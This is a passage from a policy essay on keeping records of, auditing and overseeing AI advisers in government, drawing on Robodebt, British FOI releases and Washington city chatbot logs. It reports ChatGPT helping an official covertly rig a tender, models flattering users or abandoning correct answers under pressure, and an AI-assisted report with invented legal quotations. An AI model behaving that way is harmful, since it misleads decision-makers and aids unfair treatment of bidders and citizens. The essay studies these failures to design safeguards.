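A three-month deadline for finalising legal advice is too long for a budget proposal. Robodebt went from Morrison's signature to the committee's approval in 33 days, so a department could meet the deadline and still get a scheme approved while the legal advice was in draft. Recommendation 15.2, which would require departments to attach any legal advice to the proposal, would close this gap if they counted drafts as advice.

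Under Recommendation 23.8, the Australian Public Service Commission would develop standards for documenting important decisions and discussions, and train staff in them. The government accepted this too, but the steps it described were mainly a communications strategy, promotion of existing training (including for ministers' offices) and an online course for new staff. These might improve habits, but they don't specify what an official has to write down after a phone call with a minister's office.

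The commission wanted the government to repeal section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts cabinet documents. It also wanted the *Cabinet Handbook* to stop treating the label "Cabinet document" as a sufficient reason for secrecy. A document, or part of one, would stay confidential only for an identifiable public interest reason. The government refused to repeal section 34, relying on the familiar argument that cabinet discussion must be candid.

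In September 2025 the Australian government went further and introduced a bill that would have expanded the cabinet exemption, according to the parliamentary library's Bills Digest (2025), which noted "overwhelming criticism" of the bill. *Key issues*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report (Parliament of Australia), also lists application fees and a 40-hour cap on processing a request among the disputed points. The independent senator David Pocock told SBS News (2025) that the "dangerous bill" went against the Robodebt inquiry's recommendation on cabinet secrecy.

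The *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* passed the lower house in November 2025, but the government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026 (Parliament of Australia, 2025). Senator Katy Gallagher said that the bill lacked the votes and that the government remained committed to the reform (OpenAustralia, 2026). The exemption therefore has the same scope as it did during Robodebt.

### An advice record for a budget proposal

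In an invented example, a welfare department wants to compare rent assistance claims with landlords' records and recover overpayments. It expects this to save $240 million over four years. In draft 3 of the proposal, officials mentioned that the department's lawyers thought the plan probably needed a change in the law. They left this out of draft 4. An official gives the AI adviser draft 4, the costing and the lawyers' advice, and asks it for a one-page brief for the minister.

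The table shows what the advice record should contain and how the department might fill it in.

| Field | What to keep | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The exact wording, including earlier attempts | "Summarise this for the minister on one page." Second attempt; the first asked for two pages |
| System prompt | The full text and the date of the last change | "Report any legal advice, whatever the question." Changed 4 February |
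| Documents supplied | Exact copies, plus a list of related files left out | Draft 4, costing, legal advice of 2 March. Left out: drafts 1 to 3 |
| Model version and settings | The supplier's full version name, the settings and any search tools | Version of 10 January, web search off |
| Full output | The answer before anyone edits it | Includes "Lawyers advise that the plan probably needs new legislation" |
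| Human edits | Each change, with the person, time and reason | A branch head deleted that sentence at 6.40 pm on 12 March. Reason: "too detailed" |
| Who read it | Each reader and the version they received | The minister and one aide received the edited page |
| Reasons | Why the minister followed or rejected the advice | Agreed because of the savings; no legal problem raised |

Here the human edits show the deleted warning. An investigator can compare the full output with the page the minister received and ask the branch head about the missing sentence. The last two fields show that the minister received the edited version and relied on there being no legal problem.

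But if the official had supplied only draft 4 and the costing, the AI adviser would have had no warning to report. The output would have matched the edited page, leaving the human edits field empty. This is closer to what happened in 2015, when the warning disappeared before ministers' staff began summarising. An investigator could then find the problem only through the list of related files, which would include draft 3 and the legal advice. That list should come from the department's filing system, because an official who wants to hide a document is unlikely to list it.

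The software can fill in most of the record automatically, including the question, system prompt, documents, version and output. It can also log edits if officials make them in the same system. It can't log changes made after somebody copies the text into an email, so the department should also save the final page as it went to the minister.

Software can record that a minister opened a page, but not whether the minister read it. People also have to supply the reasons for the decision, and these may become formulaic, like the draft reasons that the minister in *Carrascalao* signed unchanged. It would help to ask which point in the advice mattered most and which recommendations, if any, the minister rejected. A private secretary can write the answers down in two sentences the same day, and that note is much better evidence than a minister's memory at an inquiry eight years later.

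An official could also alter the record after a scandal begins. One protection is a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters even a comma. If the department sends the hash to an outside body on the day of the decision, that body can later check that the stored file is the original. The hash reveals nothing about the advice.

### Why an inquiry can't just ask again

An inquiry often can't reproduce the advice by putting the same question to the same model again. At each step, the software usually picks at random among the words the model rates as likely. If the model gives "unlawful" a 60 per cent chance and "risky" 40 per cent, two runs may diverge at that word, and the rest of each answer then builds on the word chosen.

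A setting usually called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, but answers can still differ slightly because the computer may do its arithmetic in a different order when handling other users' requests at the same time. If the software searches the web, answers can also differ because the pages may have changed. The department therefore has to store the original answer.

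Repeat tests can still show whether an omission was typical. Suppose investigators run the question 20 times and the legal warning appears every time. A model that omits the warning in 5 per cent of its answers would still have about a 36 per cent chance of passing that test. Investigators would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one omission at that rate. Repeating the question that often takes little effort, but it only measures how the model tends to behave, so investigators would need the stored output to see what it did on the day.

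Repeat tests also require the same model version. Suppliers retire old versions, and the second Robodebt inquiry reported 11 years after the decision it examined. If the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are available to download, a government can keep its own frozen copy, along with the software needed to run it. With a closed model, the government depends on the supplier, so the contract should require the supplier to preserve the version and let investigators use it for a fixed number of years. If the supplier won't agree, the department can at least run a standard set of test questions before the model is retired and keep the answers.

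Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be useful to investigators. If it mentions a legal problem that the answer leaves out, they know that the model had detected the problem. But the reasoning is also generated text and can omit something that strongly influenced the answer, so it may not fully explain the advice. Some suppliers also show users only a summary of the reasoning.

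Investigators can test whether a remark changed a model's advice only if the record contains the remark's exact words. Suppose an aide adds "The minister is very keen on this plan" to a question. The model could then write several paragraphs of reasoning about savings, without mentioning the minister's enthusiasm, and produce a brief with no legal warning. Investigators should run the question 20 times with the remark and 20 times without it. If the warning appears six times with the remark and 18 times without it, the remark almost certainly mattered, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning.

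### Asking for a minister's chatbot history

British ministers' use of AI is subject to freedom of information law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees that law, explains in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that the law covers both AI output and the prompts used for work if the public body holds them. If an AI tool keeps past conversations, the body must search the tool when a request covers them. Staff should also move official information from the tool to the body's own records system and keep it for a set period.

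The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) refused to release a full export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT account in February 2025, according to its *Response* (2025). A month later it answered a request limited to his work as technology secretary. It published seven of his questions with ChatGPT's answers, including requests to explain antimatter and to suggest podcasts he should appear on.

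The only question close to policy was why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, one of them a lack of government support, and suggested grants and training programmes. The release includes the question and the answer, but no dates, model version or settings. It also doesn't show whether Kyle used the answer in a speech or a policy, so the public can't tell whether it influenced a decision.

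DSIT refused two later requests. The first asked for the prompts of four other ministers in the department. DSIT confirmed that it held relevant information but refused the request as "vexatious", a legal category that includes requests that are too burdensome. It said that material it would want to withhold was scattered throughout the results. The other request covered all government ministers, and DSIT rejected it because searching would take more than 24 hours of work, the limit under the cost rules.

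These refusals may have been lawful, but they depend on how the department stores its records. If each piece of AI advice had the reference number of the submission it was used for, an official could find the record for one decision in minutes. Requesters would also do better to ask for the records of a particular decision than for everything a minister has typed.

A reply that no records exist is harder to interpret. In December 2025 the ICO accepted that the Home Office probably held no information within the scope of one request about its use of ChatGPT (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2025). This could mean that nobody had used ChatGPT in the way the requester asked about, or that nobody had kept records.

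Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Both use AI privately, Narayan for purposes including "core research" and background information. The line between private and ministerial use is unclear, because a minister may rely in a meeting on something they read at home.

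### What American city logs revealed

Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, describes thousands of pages of city officials' ChatGPT conversations that reporters obtained in Washington state. Most of the conversations are mundane, and none of the records he reviewed had a label disclosing the use of AI. Everett had told its staff in July 2024 to label AI material released to the public for policy decisions. The following spring its mayor, Cassie Franklin, sent a member of Congress a letter supporting a bill on police drones. ChatGPT had written the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt, and Franklin couldn't remember whether staff had told her that it had.

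The logs also contain corrections that would not appear in a finished report. ChatGPT summarised 29 public comments on Everett's development plan as showing "significant concerns" about rapid growth. A staff member who had read the comments replied that their overall tone supported more housing. If the staff member had not read them, the city council could have received a summary that reversed the residents' views, with no sign of the error in the text.

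The most serious case is from Bellingham, where a city employee preparing a tender for utility billing software already preferred a company called VertexOne. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that the employee asked ChatGPT to tailor a requirement to exclude a rival "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT did so without objecting, and the requirement appeared word for word in the tender documents. VertexOne won the five-year contract with a bid about $1 million higher than the rival's.

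The city hired an independent investigator, and its mayor, Kim Lund, said there was more context than the messages showed. There was no evidence that the employee stood to gain, and the requirement may not have changed the result, since the scoring committee strongly preferred VertexOne. Still, the question put to the AI revealed the requirement's purpose, while a reader of the tender would have seen a neutral technical condition among 350 others. A department that published AI output but kept the questions secret would withhold the kind of evidence that mattered most in Bellingham.

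The requests produced no chats by elected officials. Lund had used ChatGPT and Claude in her job, but told Sanford that she had not been logged in, so the conversations weren't saved. She considered the work "transitory" and therefore exempt from the duty to keep records. She may have been right, but nobody can check without the conversations. A government AI adviser should save conversations by default, and someone other than the user should decide when to delete them.

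### Deloitte's invented quotation

Poor records also make errors hard to trace. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system of automated penalties for jobseekers. Newsday (2025) says the A$440,000 report contained many apparent AI errors, including references to academic papers that don't exist. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, drew attention to the errors.

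In one error, Deloitte attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's order in *Amato*, the case that established that debts like Robodebt's were unlawful. According to a journalist's query that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations forwarded to the firm, the order has no such paragraphs and the sentences appear nowhere in it. Deloitte also gave the case a reference number that belongs to an unrelated migration case. The government received the invented passage while it was checking whether its penalties were lawful.

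The department had a chance to notice that something was wrong three days before the report was due, when an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included three footnote links to missing pages. A broken link is often a typing error, but it can also mean that the source doesn't exist, and checking takes a few minutes. After the journalist's questions in August 2025, the department checked the footnotes one by one and marked several sources "unable to find".

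It took longer to learn what had caused the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to Deloitte using particular AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte disclosed in a September letter to the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte wrote that it had told the employment department the cause. The employment department replied that "at no point" had anyone told it that AI was responsible, and asked for A$97,587.11 back. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

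Deloitte corrected the report and stood by its findings and recommendations. That may be justified, because a review of computer code can be sound even if its footnotes are wrong. But in its letter, the firm explains that it updated the methodology to record the AI tools the client had approved, and does not mention the ones it had used for the citations. Readers of such a disclosure would not learn about the AI use that probably caused the errors.

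An advice record would have settled the dispute over who knew what, because the full output and the human edits would have shown which sentences and footnotes came from a model. It would also have made the false quotation easy to catch. If the *Amato* order had been stored among the documents supplied, a text search for the quoted words would have found nothing. If the order was missing, its absence would have been a reason to ask where the quotation came from. Consultants write much official advice, so their contracts should require the same record that a department keeps for its own AI adviser.

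### Would disclosure make the advice less frank?

One argument for cabinet secrecy is that people speak less candidly when they fear being quoted, but an AI adviser doesn't have that fear. Its supplier could make it more cautious to avoid embarrassment, but testing the model protects against that better than secrecy does.

People who use an algorithmic adviser have reason to keep some records confidential. A minister might ask how to defend a benefit cut, what it would cost to drop it, and which colleagues' departments would then lose money. Publishing these questions would reveal private doubts and options that the government may never pursue. Publishing only the answers would reveal them too, since anyone who reads "the main drawbacks of cutting disability payments by 10 per cent" can work out the question. Human edits to the answers are also a form of official advice.

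If ministers expected their questions to appear in a newspaper next month, some would stop asking awkward ones. Others would switch to private accounts that the government doesn't record, which would be worse. Kendall and Narayan avoided chatbots for official work after the release of Kyle's history, and this chilling effect could be the reason. They could equally have been cautious about accuracy or security, or have routinely counted research as personal use.

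The prospect of disclosure should discourage some questions, such as the Bellingham employee's question about how to exclude a bidder secretly. But it evidently didn't deter that employee, even though Washington's public records law already applied to the messages.

Governments also often use the candour argument to withhold more than it justifies, as the Dutch government did with Palmen's memo under the Rutte doctrine. The need for candour is no reason to hide the model version or the list of sources in an AI advice record. A government could usually publish these and its assumptions when it announces the policy, with exceptions for security.

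A government could release the minister's questions after a delay. This protects ministers while they are in office and eventually gives historians a full account, but it does little for people the policy is harming. Under Australia's 20-year rule, the cabinet papers of March 2015 stay closed until about 2035, some 16 years after the government stopped averaging. A shorter delay, such as five years, would help more but could end while the same government is still in office.

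The other option is to give auditors confidential access straight away. An auditor could read the whole record within weeks and report that someone had removed a legal warning, without publishing the minister's questions. That could stop the scheme before most of the letters went out. This would suit a problem like Robodebt much better, but it depends on the auditor receiving everything, which the Ombudsman did not in 2017.

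Auditors may also lack the expertise to notice an error. Rudge knew the welfare law literature well enough to doubt Deloitte's references, which the department had accepted. As well as giving auditors confidential access, the department should therefore publish the sources and assumptions early, so that specialists outside government can check them. It can publish the minister's questions later, and if it has lodged a hash of the record, historians can tell whether anyone has changed it.

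## How can disagreement reach the minister?

A complete advice record lets an investigator find a deleted warning years later, but a minister needs to hear the warning before deciding. Many officials were willing to object to Robodebt, but their objections got lost before reaching ministers. An AI adviser's objections could get lost at the same stages.

### The people who objected to Robodebt

Officials in both departments had doubts about the scheme before ministers approved it. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, collects their doubts from the Royal Commission's findings. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was uneasy that nobody had tested the idea with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Jason Ryman, a director, shared her reservations but felt he had to push the proposal forward because time was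 short.

David Mason of Social Services wrote in November 2014 that the department would not support the proposal, because averaging was flawed and did not fit the legislation. The department's legal advice that month supported his view. But according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on to Human Services at the time.

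In January 2015, Andrew Whitecross of Social Services emailed Human Services that the plan was probably unlawful. He added that it defeated the purpose of assessing income by the fortnight, which is to pay people when they most need the money. His colleague Murray Kimber wrote in a draft email that the plan "fundamentally changes the assessment of income", but someone later toned down the wording. Serena Wilson also emailed her concerns that month. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two years later she misled the Ombudsman about the scheme.

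By February, all that remained of these objections was a note in the minute to Morrison that the scheme would need a change in the law, and by March the note was gone.

The next warnings came from people who saw the results. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. She described this as being asked "to commit a fraudulent act". Early in 2017 she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, because she thought others were misleading Campbell about how much the process had changed. Nobody acted on the warning, and Taylor left in July, feeling she had "no other option", according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*.

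Other agencies also objected. The tax office raised concerns in December 2016 about how Human Services was using its data. In July 2017, one of its senior directors asked the department to stop using the data until it could give an assurance. The Digital Transformation Agency had four days instead of four weeks to review the online system. It wrote that nobody should present its involvement as an endorsement, which protected its reputation but did not help the people receiving debts.

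Also in July 2017, the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference of administrative lawyers that averaging was unlawful. A lawyer from Human Services was in the audience and sent Campbell a summary. The department kept averaging for more than two years.

Each of these people depended on whoever received their concern to take it further, and that person could usually drop it without giving a reason. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) holds two groups mainly responsible for the illegality: the heads of the in-house legal teams, who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and senior leaders who did not press for independent advice. This allowed ministers to keep saying that the scheme was legally sound.

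Other staff may have stayed silent out of fear. Johnson (2023) reported in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* that some front-line staff would only give the Royal Commission anonymous accounts. In these, they claimed that they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal. Melissa Donnelly, who leads the main public service union, alleges that managers used the code of conduct to silence staff. A union leader has an interest in making that case, but after what happened to Taylor, her colleagues had little reason to expect a better reception.

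The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia have "genuine and receptive consultation" with front-line staff when it designs and introduces programmes (recommendation 13.1). It also recommended better ways for staff to give feedback, and processes for management to review that feedback and respond to it (recommendation 13.2).

These recommendations would help with honest mistakes, because someone like Taylor can see problems in a single file that a policy branch can't see in a spreadsheet. An AI adviser working from policy papers would miss the same problems, unless officials included staff feedback among its sources. But both recommendations leave the feedback with management. Managers who want the savings can consult staff, reply politely and carry on without telling the minister.

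### An objection the minister has to answer

In Britain, the official in charge of a department can make a minister answer an objection in writing. This official, usually the permanent secretary, is also the department's accounting officer, who answers personally to parliament for how it spends money. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, spending has to pass four tests:

- Regularity: it has a legal basis and the necessary approvals.
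- Propriety: it meets high standards of public conduct.
- Value for money: it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- Feasibility: the department can carry it out properly and on time.

If a proposal fails a test, the accounting officer tells the minister and looks for a way to change the proposal. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the accounting officer asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction, and specifies which test the proposal fails. Once the minister gives the direction, the accounting officer must carry it out "without further ado". The accounting officer also sends the papers to the Public Accounts Committee, the parliamentary committee that examines spending, and to the head of the National Audit Office. The letters are published unless the public interest requires secrecy.

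The minister's decision therefore stands, but the minister becomes accountable for it, as Durrant explains. A direction does not make an unlawful policy lawful, so a court can still strike it down.

In April 2022 the Home Office's permanent secretary did not believe there was enough evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter others from crossing the Channel. Priti Patel, the home secretary, issued a direction to proceed, according to *Ministerial Directions*, a list of examples. The direction put the main doubt about the policy on record at the start, when MPs could still ask about it, though it did not stop the policy.

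Many directions involve no real disagreement. In April 2025 the business department's permanent secretary supported rescuing British Steel's blast furnaces but could not vouch for the rescue's value or feasibility in the time available (Markson, 2025, *British Steel*). The minister replied that both thought the rescue was in the public interest (Department for Business and Trade, 2025, *Maintaining operation of British Steel’s blast furnaces*). In February 2026 the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary asked the prime minister for a direction on a severance payment to the departing cabinet secretary (Little, 2026). She lacked the time and information to judge the payment's value, and the cabinet secretary's role in managing permanent secretaries gave her a conflict of interest. The prime minister gave the direction (Cabinet Office, *Cabinet Secretary*).

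The number of ministerial directions is a poor measure of how often officials stand up to ministers. There were 19 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, against an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. The government's collection, also called *Ministerial Directions*, has none from 2011 to 2014, and it omits confidential ones. Asked whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024, the Treasury minister James Murray replied that the government does not publish that information (Murray (2026), *Ministerial Powers*).

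The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) concluded that officials were not using directions effectively. Some major projects with obvious problems, including a failed NHS computer programme, never had a direction. Accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because doing so could damage their careers. The threat of a direction may have improved other decisions in private, but nobody can tell how often.

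A similar procedure might have stopped Robodebt if the heads of both departments had known about the legal doubts and been willing to raise them. British rules require an accounting officer to personally approve every cabinet committee paper, but the Australian department heads also signed off on theirs. A direction lets the most senior official object, but it does little for more junior officials such as Colleen Taylor.

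The accounting officer's test is still useful for AI advice. HM Treasury describes it as whether the official could justify the proposal if asked to defend it. An accounting officer may take written assurances from another organisation about its analysis, but must still make the judgement personally. An official who told the Public Accounts Committee only that the AI adviser had recommended the proposal would have a weak defence.

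### Dissent from lower down

The US State Department's Dissent Channel lets diplomats of any rank disagree with policy. A diplomat sends a message to the department's policy planning staff, who pass it to the secretary of state and other senior officials. Under the department's rules, the planning staff acknowledge it within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules also forbid retaliation.

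In March 2025 a group of officers from the department and from USAID, the foreign aid agency, used the channel to oppose the agency's dismantling. The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026) reports that ten of them received an award for it from the diplomats' professional association, which publishes the journal. It credits their message with prompting congressional inquiries and closer scrutiny, though the government still closed USAID. An earlier issue of the journal (2023) says that recent dissents had led to new policies, but the association has good reason to present the channel favorably.

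The channel still existed, at least on paper, in 2026. In January, the State Department (2026) revised a part of its manual that exempts the channel's messages from the review that applies to staff's public statements. But one officer complained in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the channel "exists only for policy concerns" and does not cover how the department treats its people.

Taylor reached the head of her department without any such channel, but she had no right to a reasoned answer. If Campbell had been obliged to send one within 60 working days, someone would have had to write down why the debts were lawful, and a lawyer might have had to read the answer before it was sent.

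Intelligence agencies sometimes record disagreement in the assessment itself. In October 2002, most US agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence was too weak, and inspectors later found that Iraq had not restarted the programme. The bureau's dissent appeared in the classified estimate but not in the version released to the public that month. Including a dissent in the full document is therefore not enough if most people will read a shorter one. For cabinet papers, the summary brief should reserve a place for any objection.

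### Does it help to appoint a devil's advocate?

If nobody objects, a government could assign someone to object. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate, in three different forms. The sincere dissenter prompted the others to come up with more and better ideas than any of the devil's advocates did. One plausible reason is that people engage less with an objection when they know the speaker was told to make it.

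That is discouraging for anyone who plans to have an AI adviser argue the other side, since everyone will know that it was told to object. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging experiment, in which groups received a recommendation from one AI system and a language model then argued against either that recommendation or the group's majority view. Arguing against the recommendation showed some potential to help groups judge when to rely on it, and the extra debate usually did not make the task feel much harder.

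The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Nemeth's groups had to think of new ideas, while the groups in the later experiment had to decide whether to trust a recommendation. A language model may be good enough for the second task. Neither study involved ministers, whose colleagues may have political reasons to agree regardless of the arguments.

The order of the questions probably matters too. An official should ask the AI adviser for a neutral assessment, and keep the answer, before asking for arguments against the plan. A capable model can produce arguments against almost any plan, so ministers have more reason to take notice of a serious objection if the model raised it unprompted.

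### Will an AI adviser contradict a minister?

An AI adviser may tell a minister what they want to hear even though, unlike a permanent secretary, it has no career to protect. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

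Sycophancy can mean giving up a correct answer under pressure or approving of whatever the user has done. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues measured the first kind in *SycEval* (2025). They asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases, mostly from wrong to right. In about 15 per cent of cases, however, a model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, most often when the challenge included a citation. An aide who tells the adviser, perhaps sincerely, that "the department's 2017 legal advice settles this" would be applying that kind of pressure.

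In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right. They also rated those answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

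Suppliers have since replaced the models in *SycEval*, so its percentages are no guide to how a 2026 adviser will behave. The finding about users will probably last longer. It matters to governments because a cabinet office that chooses its AI adviser by asking ministers which one they find most helpful may end up with the one that agrees with them most.

A better way to choose an advisory system would be to test beforehand whether it withholds warnings when told what the minister wants, as an inquiry might do after a scandal. Testers would ask it about old proposals that lawyers know to be flawed, with and without a remark that the minister supports them, and count how often it drops its warning when the remark is included. They should also insist to it that a sound proposal is unlawful and check whether it agrees, because a system trained to resist ministers could start objecting to everything.

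### Can AI advisers check one another?

Several AI advisers could also review the same proposal, which would help most if they made different mistakes. The UAE already has 32 AI advisers, but they specialise in different subjects and may all run on the same model.

Language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a test with three wrong options per question, random errors would match only about a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them, so a government that buys the three best models may get less variety than it expects.

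Suppose three advisory models each miss 10 of every 100 legal problems. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss about one problem in 1,000. But if eight of the ten are problems that every model misses, the three together will still miss at least eight in 100. The government would have paid for three models and reduced its errors by a fifth at best, while ministers would feel much safer because the recommendation was unanimous.

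Advisers that can see one another's work may copy one another's mistakes. Suppose one adviser estimates the savings without checking the data, and officials accept the figure. Another adviser that reads the estimate may repeat it or take the same shortcut, and the error could spread through a whole budget. Each adviser should therefore finish its assessment before it sees the others' work.

Giving the advisers different material would probably help more than adding models. One could work from the proposal, another from the earlier drafts and legal advice, and a third from complaints and reports by front-line staff. The second could have reported in early 2015 that the legal warning had disappeared, and by 2017 the third could have raised what Taylor had seen.

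### Should an AI refuse unlawful instructions?

A permanent secretary can only object to a wasteful policy, but an official can refuse to do something illegal. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents, by which they mean systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, should refuse too. They want agents in high-stakes settings such as government to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. Earlier writers imagined translating a few rules into code, but current models can read and reason about laws as written.

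The proposal responds to a worry that obedient software could remove an obstacle to illegal government action by replacing the people who carry out orders. A government that wants to do something illegal has always needed many people to help, and some of them may refuse, resign or tell a journalist.

Robodebt supports part of this worry. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, and any officer could notice when a debt made no sense. At its peak, the automated system started about that many reviews in a week. The system could not object, and far fewer officials saw the files. But the officials who remained did not stop it. Taylor protested and left, and many of her colleagues apparently carried on. Human refusal is a safeguard, but a weaker one than it sounds when officials need their salaries and the law is uncertain.

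A law-following system might not have stopped Robodebt either. The scheme's income averaging broke social security law, which an agent limited to core constitutional and criminal law might not check. By 2017 an AI adviser would also have found conflicting legal advice within the department.

Someone must then define the law for the model. If the supplier does, a private and possibly foreign company is interpreting a country's statutes for its government. If the department does, it can instruct the model to accept whatever its own chief lawyer has approved, which would not have helped in 2017. Courts have the authority to decide, but they usually do so only after the policy has affected someone.

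Governments also differ on how much legal doubt is acceptable. HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a letter sent to British ministers in September, states that they may proceed whenever there is "a tenable legal argument", even if the legal risk is high. An AI adviser that refused to help with anything probably unlawful would be overruling that policy. The letter encourages government lawyers to suggest alternatives when a proposal faces a serious legal barrier, and an AI adviser could do the same. The letter also tells departments to consult the public less often, so fewer warnings will come from outside government and internal warnings will matter more.

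Another objection is democratic. Voters can remove a minister but not a language model, and a minister with a mandate to change a system may reasonably resent software that treats the current rules as fixed. This objection is strong for policy, because a minister must be able to ask what a scheme would look like if parliament changed the law, and an adviser that refused to discuss it would be useless. It is much weaker for clearly illegal actions, because winning an election does not entitle a minister to ignore the law.

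### Refusing, flagging and recording

An AI adviser that detects a legal problem can refuse the task, flag the problem in its answer, or record it and notify someone. The choice depends partly on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose it reviews 1,000 proposals a year, of which 20 are unlawful. If it objects to 18 of the unlawful proposals and 98 (10 per cent) of the lawful ones, fewer than one in six of its objections are right. If it refused to work on any of these 116 proposals, it would hold up 98 lawful ones. If it flagged them instead, a lawyer would have 116 to read, or two or three a week.

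| | What happens | Main advantage | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The adviser won't do the task | Nobody can use it to carry out the plan | An aide rewords the request or uses another tool |
| Flag | The adviser does the task and includes a warning | The minister can weigh the risk | Someone deletes the warning or the minister skips it |
| Record and notify | The adviser sends the warning to a named lawyer, who must reply in writing | An aide can't remove the warning alone | The lawyer approves everything, or staff avoid the adviser |

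For most policy advice, flagging and notifying are better than refusing, and the two could be combined along the lines of the British ministerial direction. The lawyer's reply would go into the summary brief beside the warning. If the lawyer agreed that the plan was probably unlawful, the minister could still proceed on a tenable argument, but only after signing a statement that he or she had read the warning. In 2015 that would have required someone to answer the legal doubt rather than just delete it. For a scheme on that scale, the reply should come from outside the department, like the independent opinion Kilgour described.

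Refusal makes more sense when the request is dishonest and no serious legal argument could justify it. Examples include requests to invent evidence, backdate a document or remove legal advice from a file that an ombudsman has asked for. When the employee in Bellingham wanted to exclude a bidder secretly, ChatGPT helped without objecting. A government's own adviser should refuse such a request and tell someone other than the person who made it.

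## Who should check the AI adviser, and with what powers?

A warning can stay inside a department even when the right person receives it, so someone outside has to be able to find it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could have done so when it investigated Robodebt in 2017, but officials misled the investigators, who concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law. This may have been worse than no investigation, because the government could cite an independent finding against its critics.

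The investigators sensibly asked what legal advice the department had, but they relied on the department to decide what belonged in the answer. An auditor who asks a cabinet office for a representative sample of its AI advice would rely on the office in the same way.

### What the Ombudsman can do now

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made five recommendations about the Ombudsman's investigations. The two most important were a legal duty on department heads and staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman (21.1), and a right for the Ombudsman to access an agency's records directly, as the Auditor-General can (21.2). An Australian parliamentary committee noted that the existing law contained no such duty.

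Parliament passed both measures, and they took effect on 15 February 2025. Fellows, in *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25*, thought the bill went further in some respects than the commission had asked. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* says officials should hand over anything that could reasonably be relevant, even if the Ombudsman's request did not mention it. That would have covered the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which the department withheld. Officials who don't help may face sanctions. Officials should also promptly give investigators a device for searching the department's systems, and the bill allowed for searches from outside the building, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*.

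The other three recommendations were more modest. The Ombudsman would keep a log of communications with the department (21.4) and retain the power to have legal questions referred to the new tribunal (21.5). The government accepted only in principle the recommendation that a department's lawyers oversee its replies (21.3). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet pointed out that the lawyers might be involved in the matter under investigation, and promised instead that nobody directly involved would lead the reply. For a case like Robodebt, this improves on the original recommendation, because the lawyers' advice was part of what the Ombudsman needed to examine.

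In February 2026 the prime minister's department told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that all five were in place, and Kilgour thought they would be enough to prevent a repeat of Wilson's conduct. They should make it harder to hide a document. But the 2017 investigators also saw a favourable legal opinion, and even with access to every file, they would have needed a good lawyer of their own to recognise that the opinion was wrong.

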